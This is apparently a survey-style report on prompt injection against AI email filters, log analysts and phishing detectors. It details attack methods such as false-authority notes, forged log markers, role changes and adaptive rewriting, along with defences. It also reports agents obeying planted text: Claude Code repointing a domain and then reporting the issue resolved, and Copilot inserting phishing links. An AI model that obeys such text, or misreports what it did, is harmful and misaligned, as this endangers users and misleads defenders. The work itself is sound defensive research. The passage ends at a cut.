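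BrowseSafe-Guard did outperform the other models, but its lead is overstated because it had trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, while the others had only the prompt. The collection also over-represents injections that software can find. Most of it comes from pages that a browser agent in everyday use had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and a page became a candidate only if the agent's own classifier or a list of text cues had flagged it. Three language models then voted twice each on whether the page contained an injection, and a page needed four of the six votes. Only 5.3% of about 1.09 million candidates passed, which suggests that a sensitive first check can raise many false alarms. An injection that both the classifier and the cues missed could never enter the collection, so the detection rates probably overstate what these detectors would catch on the open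 web.

How well a filter detects an injection depends on which version of the page it reads, even when every version contains the whole injection. In Markdown, detection dropped by only about 4 percentage points for blunt commands to ignore instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for three subtler types, including attempts to give the model a new role. gpt-oss-20b caught 74% of attacks in its best single version and 88% when a flag on any of the three versions counted. Checking all three versions costs about three times as much and produces more false alarms.

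Some agents process pages only as screenshots, and detectors differ more on screenshots than on HTML. A separate BrowseSafe-Guard detector for screenshots caught 93% of the injections, with 6% false positives. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 83%, with 28% false positives. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, caught only 25% in screenshots, compared with about 95% in HTML.

A language model used as a judge might also obey the text it is judging, as in Willison's example. Fixed answer formats and separate calls make this harder but do not rule it out.

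### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it when doing other work. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen of the models a normal task on each attacked page and compared the result with the same model's verdict on the page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection (8,182 of 11,035), it had flagged that injection when asked about it separately. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, Opus 5.5 on 16% and GPT-6 Astra on under 2%.

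These numbers include partial obedience, because the judge, GPT-5.4, counted any movement towards the injected instruction, such as adopting the requested tone. The agents were also told to finish the job without asking for confirmation. A second experiment found that the attacker's full goal was much harder to reach. Still, an email assistant's ability to spot injections protects its user only if the product runs the check as a separate step and acts on the result.

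The second experiment used adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to how the target behaves. Chen and colleagues used 1,024 tasks and seven models, and started each attack with the original injection. If it failed, other language models read a record of what had gone wrong and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. The original injections reached their full goal in 0.5% to 4% of tasks. After revision, the attack success rate was 31% against Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. Goals that required the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, were harder to reach than goals that only affected its answer (8% versus 41% for Sonnet 5).

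Chen and colleagues then put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of one of the weaker targets, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the agent received a notice instead of any page the filter flagged.

| | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Normal tasks completed on clean pages | 97.9% | 91.2% |

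The detector blocked 95% of the original injections, but an attacker with 64 attempts usually succeeded. Nearly all of the successful attacks (848 of 862) were on pages that the detector had passed as clean. The other 14 succeeded even though the page was blocked, in some cases because the attacker's aim was to disrupt the task. False alarms caused the fall in completed tasks. Whether a real attacker can make 64 attempts depends on the product. An email sender who never learns what the filter decided has much less feedback than the attacker in this experiment had.

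### Reading the model's own signals

The last method watches the model as it reads. A language model contains many units called attention heads, each of which determines how much one token draws on every earlier token. An injected instruction tends to pull some of them away from the operator's instructions. Qin and colleagues measured this pull for each head, at the point where the model has read everything but written nothing, as

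$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}}}$$

where $S_{\text{ins}}$ is the attention on the operator's instructions and $S_{\text{data}}$ the attention on the outside text. (They add a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) A value near 1 means that the head is attending almost entirely to the operator.

Their system, BASIS, feeds these values to two simple probes. The first estimates whether an injection is present, and the second estimates whether the model is about to follow it. BASIS rejects the input only if both scores are high. On six open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the presence probe reached an AUROC of 1.000, as did Attention Tracker, an earlier detector of the same kind. Detecting an injection in Qwen3-8B took only about ten heads. Predicting whether the injection would work took between 100 and 300 heads, mostly different ones.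 The presence score predicted this poorly, with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.95 for the dedicated probe.

An injection can be present in a text without succeeding, because models resist many injections. Qin and colleagues placed 500 injections in texts that Qwen3-8B had to label as positive or negative, and varied the operator's prompt.

| Operator's prompt | Injections that worked | Failed injections that BASIS rejected | Working injections that BASIS passed, as a share of all 500 |
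|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 178 | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| With separate roles | 265 | 8.9% | 3.8% |
| With markers around the outside text | 43 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| With the task repeated and explicit safety rules (two versions) | 0 | 0–0.2% | 0% |

With the strongest prompts, no injection worked, so a detector that rejected every text containing an injection would have blocked 500 jobs that the model could have done correctly. The other detectors in the comparison rejected between 86% and 100% of the texts with failed injections. BASIS was less precise on other tasks. In translation, it needlessly rejected 31% of the texts with failed injections across the six models.

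Known-answer detection, an older method, gives the model a key to repeat and raises an alarm if the model doesn't repeat it. Its AUROC was 0.98 on Gemma 2 2B, which injections hijack easily, and 0.50 on Qwen3-8B, which usually repeated the key with or without an injection. The method therefore measures whether an attack worked and is useless for finding one that failed.

Whether a security product should look for any attempted injection or only for those that would work depends on how it uses the result. A translation service can reasonably ignore an injection that won't work, but an email filter shouldn't. Few honest senders hide instructions to a filter in their emails, so even a failed attempt is evidence about the sender. The second probe would be more useful for deciding whether to trust the model's summary of the email.

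The probes add very little computation, since the model has to read the text anyway. But they need the model's attention values, which a company using a closed model through an online service normally can't see. An attacker who can see the probes' scores can also optimise injections against them. Qin and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B in four tests of 50 samples each. In the worst test, 24% of the injections both worked and got past BASIS, compared with 0.6% of ordinary injections. BASIS stopped every working injection in the other three.

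### From an email summary to a phishing message

The attack that an email filter most needs to stop may be one that targets the recipient's AI assistant rather than the filter's own model. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published by the security company Permiso in March 2026, describes such an attack on Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. The attacker sends a routine-looking business email that ends with an instruction to Copilot. Formatting can hide this instruction from the reader. When the recipient clicks "Summarize", Copilot writes a normal summary and adds what the attacker asked for, in this case a security alert about an unrecognised sign-in, with a link.

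A recipient who has learned to distrust alerts in emails may still trust this one, because it appears in Microsoft's summary panel, in Copilot's layout and tone. The email contains nothing obviously suspicious to report. In one test, Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put some of their content into the attacker's link, so a click could have sent internal information to the attacker.

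The result depended on where the user asked for the summary. The button in Outlook did not follow the injected instructions when they were obvious, but its behaviour became less predictable when the email was longer and more natural. The Outlook chat pane was usually less likely to follow them, and Copilot in Teams was the most likely. Permiso gives no success rates, so these tests show only what could happen. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within five days of the report on 23 January, finished rolling out a fix on 11 March and published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133 the next day.

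### Prompt injection protection in Microsoft Defender

Fixing Copilot doesn't keep injected emails out of the mailbox, where other assistants may read them. Microsoft (2025) described detection as one of several layers of defense, along with separating untrusted text from instructions and limiting the damage. In July 2026 it added a layer at the point of delivery, telling administrators that Defender for Office 365, its email-security product, would detect emails that try to manipulate AI assistants and agents (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft listed attempts to steal information, discover which tools an agent has and expose its operator's instructions. It didn't list attempts to make a filter classify an email as harmless, which account for almost all the injections that Sublime sees.

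Defender labels a detected email "High Confidence Phish", the same category it uses for the clearest ordinary phishing. It automatically quarantines high-confidence threats before an assistant can process them. Administrators can report false positives and set exceptions. A preview began in early July, and Microsoft postponed general release from early September to early October. The protection is on by default for customers with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5.

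Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) identifies shared mailboxes as a possible gap. Copilot can read a shared mailbox, such as one for customer enquiries, if the user has access to it, so shared mailboxes that receive outside email need the same licence. The article also describes a rule that stops Copilot from using external email in its answers. This rule covers messages that have already arrived and works for organisations without Plan 2.

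No detection rate or false-positive rate for the Defender feature appears to be public. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks*, reports the company's count of almost 10,000 attempts caught in four weeks. That is roughly 350 a day, far fewer than the two million messages a day that the tag-character signature flagged at its peak. The count excludes missed attempts, and it doesn't show how many of the quarantined emails were newsletters or security bulletins.

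## Can text planted in a log mislead an AI security analyst?

Text planted in a log can mislead an AI security analyst, but the success rate depends heavily on the model, the task and the wording. When Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini in May 2026, the model labelled 68% of malicious log entries benign when planted text falsely claimed to come from the SOC's administrator. A forged end-of-log marker corrupted 96% of summaries. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label. Success rates in tests on other models range from 0% to 88%, partly because researchers counted different things as success.

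### Why delivery costs nothing

An attacker can plant an instruction in a log with the same request that carries out the attack. For example, a request that attempts an SQL injection can also include an instruction for the model to overlook the attempt. The attacker doesn't have to get past a filter, as with an email, or wait for a model to visit, as with a web page.

Blocking a malicious request may not help, because firewalls log what they block. SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an August 2026 demonstration by Tenet, a startup that sells protection against rogue AI agents. Cloudflare's firewall blocked a request containing malicious instructions and logged its full text. When an analyst asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to review the event, the agent followed the instructions and pointed the company's web domain at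 the attacker. It then reported the problem as resolved. Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten. It required the agent to have permission to change the domain's settings.

Designers of AI security analysts seem to have paid little attention to text planted in logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which presents an AI agent for investigating intrusions, surveyed earlier systems and found none that treated log fields as partly written by attackers. The paper discusses the risk but does not implement a defence.

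### The Windows log-on test

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* (2025) gives three examples of misleading summaries. (A SIEM is a system that collects and searches an organisation's logs.) In one, a consultant at LevelBlue, a security company, planted text in the user-agent field of a web request. In another, the consultant planted it in the username of a failed log-on to a server. Both times, a model followed the planted instruction to replace the attacker's network address with a false one and not mention the change.

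The third example used Windows, though the company withheld Microsoft's name until it published *Scenario 3* in 2026. When a log-on fails, Windows records the username and domain that the visitor entered. The documentation the consultant checked limited usernames to 20 characters, which leaves little room for an instruction, but the consultant submitted 120 characters in each field and all 240 appeared in the log. The consultant then used the two fields to tell the model to blame the attempt on a payroll computer. The model's summary named that computer and a false address, and recommended investigating the address, which could have led a real analyst to spend the next hour on the wrong machine.

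Microsoft's security response centre decided that the issue, which concerns Windows event logging, did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. LevelBlue's test is not evidence about Microsoft's AI products, because LevelBlue used its own short prompt and does not name the model that wrote the summary. Microsoft's decision is defensible, since shorter fields would not solve the problem. A false claim of authority can take fewer than ten words, and truncating a long username would destroy evidence that someone had tried something strange.

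The maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, did change their logging. The security company Eye Security found that OpenClaw stored text from outsiders' requests word for word in logs that the assistant may later read to fix its own faults. In Eye Security's sandbox test, OpenClaw detected the planted text and raised an alert. According to PointGuard AI's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw Creates Indirect Prompt Injection Risk*, the patched version cleans and shortens such text before logging it. OpenClaw writes and reads these logs itself, so its maintainers could change the format more freely than Microsoft, whose event logs feed many other companies' tools.

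### Four kinds of planted text

LevelBlue published one successful output for each type of log but no success rate. Pandey and Bhujang ran a larger test, with 200 synthetic log entries for each combination of attack, task and defence. Of these, 120 recorded attacks such as SQL injection, path traversal (requests for files outside the public part of a site) and attempts to log in with stolen passwords. The other 80 were harmless. The researchers planted text in one randomly chosen field that an attacker could control in each malicious entry, and left the harmless entries unchanged.

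They compared four kinds of text:

- A **plain override** orders the model to disregard its earlier instructions.
- **False authority** poses as a note from someone in charge, for example a SOC administrator who has approved the entry.
- **Forged structure** imitates the product's own formatting, for example with a fake end-of-log marker followed by a fake verdict.
- A **disguised order** has a prefix that makes it look like encoded text. The order after the prefix was in plain English, so this part of the test says little about text that really is encoded.

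GPT-4o mini then either labelled the entry, summarised it or recommended a response. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry benign, or if its recommendation was to do nothing or discouraged escalation. A summary counted as corrupted if it accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or reached a benign conclusion that the entry contradicted. The table gives the success rates without any defence.

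| Planted text | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain override | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Forged structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Disguised order | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 120 malicious entries per cell, the larger rates have a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that plain overrides fail because developers train models against that well-known phrase. This makes a filter's success against overrides less impressive. The phrase rules in prompt-shield, for example, did far better on overrides, which even this small model mostly resisted, than on subtler injections.

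Summaries are more exposed than labels because writing one involves choosing which evidence to mention and how strongly to state it. Forged structure corrupted about 115 of the 120 summaries, yet none contained an explicit benign label. The summaries mostly omitted the attack, understated it or concluded that no action was needed. Software that checks summaries for a benign verdict would have missed nearly all of the successful attacks. A better check would start from the log entry and test whether the summary mentions the attack.

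Pandey and Bhujang quote a corrupted summary in which the entry "has been classified as benign". That is hard to reconcile with a count of zero, unless they counted only formal labels and not every use of the word. Either way, a search for "benign" would miss a summary that leaves out the attack.

### Labels, scrubbing and fixed answers

The test included three defences that a product team could add without retraining the model. The first, labelled fields, puts each log field between named tags and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. The second keeps the tags and adds a keyword scrubber, which replaces likely injection text with a marker before the model reads it. The third keeps the tags but replaces the scrubber with a constraint on the output, so the product can show only a fixed label or a prewritten sentence.

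The next table shows how the two more effective kinds of text fared. The last column averages all four kinds over all three jobs.

| Defence | False authority: labels / summaries / recommendations | Forged structure: labels / summaries / recommendations | Average, all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% / 49% / 34% | 17% / 96% / 39% | 26.6% |
| Labelled fields | 15% / 44% / 11% | 17% / 75% / 37% | 17.3% |
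| Labelled fields and scrubbing | 22% / 35% / 21% | 22% / 27% / 8% | 13.2% |
| Labelled fields and constrained output | 33% / 24% / 20% | 16% / 38% / 10% | 11.8% |

The averages understate the problem because half of the attacks they include hardly ever worked. For false authority and forged structure alone, the average success rate falls from about 51% without a defence to 23% with scrubbing and 24% with constrained output. An attacker who has read the results would use one of those two attacks. The results also show no real difference between scrubbing and constrained output, the two strongest defences, and no condition combined them.

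False claims of authority succeeded more often when the product restricted the model's answer as well as labelling the fields. They succeeded against 15% of entries (18) with labelled fields alone and 33% (about 40) with both, a rise well beyond the margin of error. The restriction acts after the model has read the entry, so it can't stop the false claim from influencing the model. Pandey and Bhujang argue that when the model has few answers to choose from, its deference to the supposed administrator leads it to label more entries benign. The rise could also come from the software that converts answers into permitted labels, since it has to turn a hedged answer into one label or another. Their test doesn't separate these explanations.

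Scrubbing planted text also removes evidence of the attack. Plain overrides succeeded in 15% of summaries with the scrubber and 5% with labelled fields alone. The deleted words may have made the attack easier to detect, though Pandey and Bhujang offer no explanation. They also publish no results for the 80 harmless entries, so the false-alarm rate of these defences is unknown.

For products in use, they recommend, but did not test, showing analysts which field each piece of evidence came from and requiring the model to cite specific fields for any benign judgement. An analyst could then see that the only support for "approved by the administrator" was a browser name the attacker had typed.

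### A simulated analyst gets it wrong

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program that replaces the model and always gives the same answer to the same input. Other researchers can run it without paying for a model. Its success rates came from earlier studies of prompt injection, so comparing it with GPT-4o mini shows how well those studies predict a later model's behaviour.

The simulation predicted the real results poorly. It predicted that plain overrides would hide 92% of malicious entries from an undefended classifier, but the real figure was 0%. It was close for forged structure in undefended summaries, predicting 95% when the actual rate was 96%, but it underestimated how often that attack would survive the defences. Across the 16 conditions for each job, its average error was 30 percentage points for labels, 27 for summaries and 22 for recommendations. The correlation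 between predicted and actual rates was 0.22 for labels and below 0.5 for the other two jobs.

GPT-4o mini is now old too, so its rates may be just as poor a guide to current models. Another weakness is that the logs were synthetic. Real log systems shorten, rearrange and drop fields, which could break an injection or help it. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, traces which attacker-written fields survive in a production system at Salesforce and reach the agents built on it.

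### Why other tests give such different rates

A July 2026 benchmark called LogInject produced much higher figures. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained planted text. The attacks were meant to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the output. Without added defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three production models, and up to 88.2%.

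A combination of input filtering, stricter prompts and output checks cut the success rate by 90.4% and left 8.4%. The abstract doesn't say which baseline the reduction refers to, but the two numbers imply one:

$$\frac{8.4\%}{1 - 0.904} = 87.5\%$$

This is close to the maximum of 88.2%, and rounding can explain the difference. A fall from the average of 83.4% to 8.4% would be a reduction of only 89.9%. The 90.4% is therefore probably the reduction for the most successful case, so subtracting it from the average would be wrong.

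The success rate was much lower on small open models. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports 362 successes in 2,250 runs (16.1%) on five models with at most nine billion parameters. The planted text, in the user-agent field of a web request, was meant to make the model's summary give the attacker's email address as the incident contact. The product under test searched a set of logs for relevant entries, then passed those to the model. The researchers varied the size of the log set and the form of the planted entry, with 50 runs per model in each condition.

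| Logs in the set | One planted entry | Repeated planted entries | One entry disguised as a security event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 1.2% | 0% |

The 16.1% is the average of these nine cells. In two of them the search never retrieved the planted entry, so the model never received it. Leaving those two out raises the average to 20.7%. In two other cells the model received the planted entry every time but never gave out the address. Repeating the entry made the attack less successful in the smallest set, perhaps because the repetition looked like noise.

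An organisation can't rely on the volume of its logs for protection, because an analyst investigating an incident narrows the search to a few relevant entries. With ten logs, a single planted entry succeeded in every run on Qwen 2.5 7B and in 90% of runs on Mistral 7B. Phi-3 Mini had the lowest average success rate across all nine conditions, at 2.4%. Emerging Evaluations Project cautions that a model may resist because it generally follows instructions poorly, which would also make it a worse analyst.

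The operator's prompt can matter as much as the model. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight larger models on 32 attacks hidden in cloud logs, running each attack five times per model. The models acted as agents for fixing faults, with tools that appeared to run commands. An attack succeeded if the agent's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one. When the prompt allowed agents to fix problems, the success rate was 86.2% against Llama 3.3 70B, 53.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 52.5% against GPT-4o, 8.8% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding a sentence that told agents to report their findings without making repairs cut the rate to 0% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for Gemini, but Llama still issued the planted command in 30% of trials.

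When Llama had permission to make repairs, it also ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials on harmless logs, so not all of its failures show a special weakness to attackers. Some of those logs described repairs that someone had already finished. Sonnet ran the attacker's command in 0% of the attack trials, but it ran some other dangerous command in 19.4% of them. In one case Gemini recognised an instruction as suspicious and removed the attacker's web address, but still ran the rest of the command.

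| Test | Models | What counted as success | Rate without added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | GPT-4o mini | The output hides or plays down an attack | 0–96% by task and text, average 26.6% |
| Karanjai and colleagues | Three production models | The attack achieves one of four aims | Average 83.4%, maximum 88.2% |
| Emerging Evaluations Project | Five small open models | The summary gives the attacker's address as a contact | 0–60.4% by condition, average 16.1% |
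| Shah | Eight larger models | The agent runs the exact planted command | 0–86.2% by model |

Readers can't use the last column to rank the models, because no two tests used the same attacks or defined success the same way. An average also depends on how many weak attacks or unfavourable conditions the researchers included. The ranges are more useful because they show that the same model can resist one text completely and follow another most of the time.

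### What filters miss in logs

Injection filters do badly on logs. Shah ran the 32 attacks through three of them. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and ProtectAI's open detector each flagged one, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. All three flagged the same attacks without the log formatting. Timestamps, error codes and service names apparently make a planted command look like routine advice to an engineer.

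A product might therefore check each attacker-written field separately, before joining it to the rest of the line, and then check the whole batch of log entries. Checking only one entry at a time can miss planted text that is split over several entries, because the filter gets only fragments while the model reads them together. When Karanjai and colleagues split the text this way, the attack succeeded 76.4% of the time. Doing both checks would cover more attacks, but it would take more computing and probably cause more false alarms.

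Neither check would reliably detect a lie that contains no instruction. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) point out that current defences look for instructions, whereas an attacker can plant a false statement and let the model draw the wrong conclusion. For example, an attacker might add a log entry that describes a scan as part of scheduled maintenance. Known-answer detection would miss this because the model would still repeat its key.

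Such statements do not always work. Breitinger and colleagues cite a test by Thornton in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit had no significant effect on eight code-review models. The 68% figure for false authority doesn't show how well a claim alone would work in a log, because those texts also included an instruction to mark the entry benign.

Another option is to keep most of the log away from the model. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) describes Sieve, a system in which the model reads the analyst's question and some examples of the log's format, then writes a program to search the full log. If the analyst asks for addresses with ten failed log-ons in five minutes, the program counts the failures, so a planted claim of authority does not change the count. On complex questions, Sieve's average error rate was 0.10, compared with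 0.34 for the kind of script an analyst might write in under ten minutes. The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4.

Those tests measured accuracy on ordinary logs. Sieve's prompt includes a sample of real log lines, so planted text could still reach the model and distort the program it writes, but the analyst can inspect that program before relying on its answer.

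## Can a phishing site talk its way past an AI detector?

A phishing site can often get past an AI detector by including text addressed to the model, though a strong model with good defences still flags nearly all such sites. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) planted such text in fake login pages and asked four models whether the pages were phishing. GPT-5 missed 39.9% of the pages with a basic prompt and 0.3% with a defence that included a list of brands' genuine domains. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, missed 84.7% with the basic prompt and 61.7% with the defence.

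### From brand lists to language models

Most phishing sites imitate a company the visitor trusts. Older detectors identify the company a page imitates, then check whether the page is on one of that company's domains. For example, they class a page with Adobe's logo as phishing if it isn't on one of Adobe's domains. According to *KnowPhish* (2024), these detectors rely on a database of brands' logos and genuine domains. They can miss a page that imitates a brand outside the database, or one that names the brand in text without showing a logo.

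A detector built on a language model typically receives the page's address, its HTML code and a screenshot, plus a prompt with instructions to return a verdict and a reason. The model can recognize many brands from its training, and it can also use other evidence, such as an unexpected reward or a warning about the visitor's account.

Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, compared both kinds of detector on 19,131 real phishing sites from 2024 and 243 legitimate sites. They gave two older detectors, Phishpedia and PhishIntention, an extended list of brands.

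| Detector | Phishing sites flagged | Genuine sites flagged | Genuine sites marked "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 2.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama (open-weight) | 70.1% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | 43.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| PhishIntention | 31.8% | 0.4% | 0% |

The closed language models caught more than twice as many phishing sites as the older detectors. PhishIntention could not have done much better on this collection, because it looks for both a logo and a login form, and only 46.5% of the phishing sites had both. The false-positive rates are less certain, since GPT-4.1's 2.9% represents only seven sites. GPT-4.1 also labeled 54 genuine sites "uncertain", which may matter more for a security product because its developers have to decide whether it should block those sites.

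Reassuring content can mislead a language model even on ordinary phishing sites. Ji and Kim examined 100 such sites that GPT-4.1 had wrongly classified as genuine, and found that its explanations for 63 of them cited some sign of trustworthiness.

These detectors are cheap enough for large-scale use. *CLASP* (2025) describes a system that examines a site's address, screenshot and code separately and stops as soon as one of them looks like phishing. It takes 2.78 seconds per site and costs $3.18 per thousand sites. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Amazon uses on about 60,000 high-risk links a week. On 2,765 links from social media and forums, it caught 91% of the phishing sites with a precision of 93%.

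### What the model reads and the visitor doesn't

A phishing site has to convince a visitor that it is genuine. A notice describing the page as a security exercise would spoil the deception if the visitor read it, but the attacker can put the notice where only the model is likely to read it. Koide and colleagues identify six such places:

- the page's title and description, which browsers show briefly or not at all
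- scripts and comments in the code
- displayed text that visitors overlook, such as tiny or very faint print
- elements that the browser doesn't display
- images containing text
- the page's address, which many visitors never inspect.

Some email filters compare the displayed page with its code, which can expose some of this text. But searching the code can't reveal words that exist only inside an image.

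Koide and colleagues wrote 25 messages with five aims. They copied the login pages of ten frequently imitated brands, including Amazon, Microsoft and WhatsApp, and planted each message at eight points in the code of each copy. The resulting 2,000 pages covered every place except the web address. The table shows how often the messages worked when the prompt simply asked whether the page was a phishing site.

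| Aim | What the planted text does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless pretext | Describes the page as research, training or a demonstration | 58.3% on GPT-5, 97.3% on Grok 4 Fast |
| Changed role | Gives the model a new persona, such as a trusting or hurried person | 35.6% on GPT-5, 85.2% on Llama 4 |
| Provoked refusal | Raises a forbidden topic so that the model declines to answer | 15.9% on GPT-5, 84.4% on Llama 4 |
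| Broken output format | Asks for an answer that the product's software can't read | Second most effective aim overall |
| Exhausted resources | Demands a very long or encoded answer | 42.8% on GPT-5, 70.0% on Llama 4 |

An attack counted as successful whenever the model failed to return a valid phishing verdict. In one case, GPT-5 followed an instruction to answer as a police dog and gave "Woof" as its verdict instead of true or false, though its explanation still correctly described the signs of phishing. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how the product handles an invalid verdict.

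The planted text probably caused all these failures, because every model had flagged all ten login pages in five trials without it. Koide and colleagues also put each page on a domain of random letters, which should have made the phishing easy to recognise. They expect failure rates to be at least this high for less familiar brands. However, the messages were static, and the researchers wrote them without knowing the product's prompt.

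Text in the code generally worked better than text that the model could see in the screenshot. Messages in scripts and comments succeeded against Llama 4 on 98.6% of pages, while faint but displayed text succeeded against GPT-5 on only 5.2%. Text in images worked less well than text in code against Gemma 3 27B, a small open-weight model from Google, probably because it is bad at reading images. Models with better vision may be more vulnerable to text in images.

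The sixth place Koide and colleagues tested was the web address, where they tried five messages and left the pages themselves unchanged. The messages succeeded against GPT-5 in 20% of the tests, and all 40 successes came from one that told the model to ignore its instructions. In those 40 tests, GPT-5 refused to answer rather than calling the page genuine. Attackers can also try to provoke refusals from models that inspect malware.

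### Existing detectors and real sites

Koide and colleagues also tested two tasks that earlier detectors give to a model: deciding whether a page asks for login details and naming the brand. *KnowPhish* uses both tasks, and *PhishAgent* (2024) uses the second before it checks the domain. Planted text changed the answer about login details on 25% of pages for Llama 4 and 20% for GPT-5. It changed the brand on 12.5% of pages for GPT-5 and at most 5% for the other three models. Each rate comes from only 40 pages, and the researchers recreated the tasks instead of running the complete detectors. Still, an error in either task can make the final verdict wrong, since a domain check doesn't help if the model has named the wrong brand.

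In tests by Koide and colleagues, state-of-the-art models were also vulnerable on real phishing sites. The researchers searched urlscan.io, a service that scans and records web pages, for known injection phrases on malicious sites. They found no clear case of a criminal using the technique, although a phrase search would miss a well-written pretext.

The closest known case is the ad for "military glasses" that Palo Alto Networks found. It used a version of the harmless pretext on an AI ad reviewer, with hidden text saying that a compliance team had already validated the content.

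### How InjectDefuser works

Koide and colleagues' defence, InjectDefuser, has three parts. The first is a stricter prompt that puts unpredictable boundaries around the page's code and tells the model not to follow any instructions inside them. The second looks up the genuine domains of the brand the page appears to imitate. The third checks the format of the model's answer.

Suppose a criminal copies the login page of the fictional Larkfield Bank, including its logo and password form, onto a domain of random letters. An invisible element describes the page as a university training exercise that collects no data. A model with the basic prompt may accept this claim. In the tests, GPT-5 cleared a page with a similar notice, and the reasons in its output were that the page had a stated academic purpose and was not meant to collect personal data.

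InjectDefuser would process the bank page in five steps:

1. Software extracts the page's title and description, and a small language model finds the name "Larkfield Bank" in them.
2. The software searches a database for that name and retrieves the bank's genuine domain.
3. It generates a random identifier and puts the page's code between two markers that contain it.
4. It sends the main model the marked code, the screenshot, the bank's genuine domain and the page's address, split into parts so that the real domain is easy to find. The prompt tells the model to reject excuses such as research or education.
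5. It checks that the answer contains the required fields and permitted values. It corrects small errors and flags serious ones as possible injection.

The random identifier protects against forged structure, such as the fake end-of-log marker in Pandey and Bhujang's test, because the criminal can't predict the identifier that a real marker would contain.

The domain lookup helps even if the model accepts the training story. The story may explain why the copy exists, but the lookup shows, independently of the page's content, that Larkfield Bank doesn't use this domain. A customer who types a password into the form would be giving it to someone other than the bank, whatever the page's supposed purpose. In the successful defences that Koide and colleagues examined, the models treated such stories as unverifiable and judged the page by the harm it could do.

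InjectDefuser gives the genuine domain to the model only as guidance, so the model can still ignore it. A product could instead have ordinary software compare the domains and flag any mismatch on a login page, as the older detectors do. The training story would not affect that comparison.

### What the defence achieved

Each cell in the next table gives the attack success rates for the basic prompt, a detailed phishing-analysis prompt from the researchers' earlier work, and InjectDefuser, in that order.

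| Model | Text planted in the page | Text planted in the address |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% / 10.1% / 0.3% | 20.0% / 1.0% / 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% / 76.2% / 26.1% | 33.5% / 2.0% / 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% / 55.4% / 36.7% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% / 75.6% / 61.7% | 22.0% / 16.0% / 7.0% |

About three quarters of GPT-5's improvement on planted page text came with the detailed prompt, before Koide and colleagues added any specific defence against injection. The same prompt made Grok 4 Fast more vulnerable, perhaps because the model treated planted instructions as part of a long task description. Product teams therefore can't assume a prompt that protects one model will protect another.

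Koide and colleagues tested the three parts of InjectDefuser together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, and that removing one at a time would create unrealistic systems.

GPT-5 correctly flagged 1,995 of the 2,000 pages, but explicitly mentioned an injection in its explanation for only 871. Its answers for the five pages it missed were all in a broken format. A product that treated every unreadable answer as a phishing verdict would have caught those pages, as well as those where text in the address provoked a refusal. But this rule would also block genuine sites whenever the model had an unrelated fault, and Koide and colleagues leave open whether it would be practical.

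InjectDefuser did not stop any model from recognising the ten login pages when they contained no planted text. False alarms on genuine sites are a more likely drawback, because a model given strong warnings about injection may mistake a site's ordinary instructions to visitors for an attack. The domain lookup should reduce this risk by confirming that a genuine site is on the right domain.

With GPT-5, processing a site took 14.65 seconds on average, of which the defence added 3.08 seconds. The longer prompt added at least 573 tokens per site, which costs about $0.72 per thousand sites.

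### When the domain lookup gives the wrong answer

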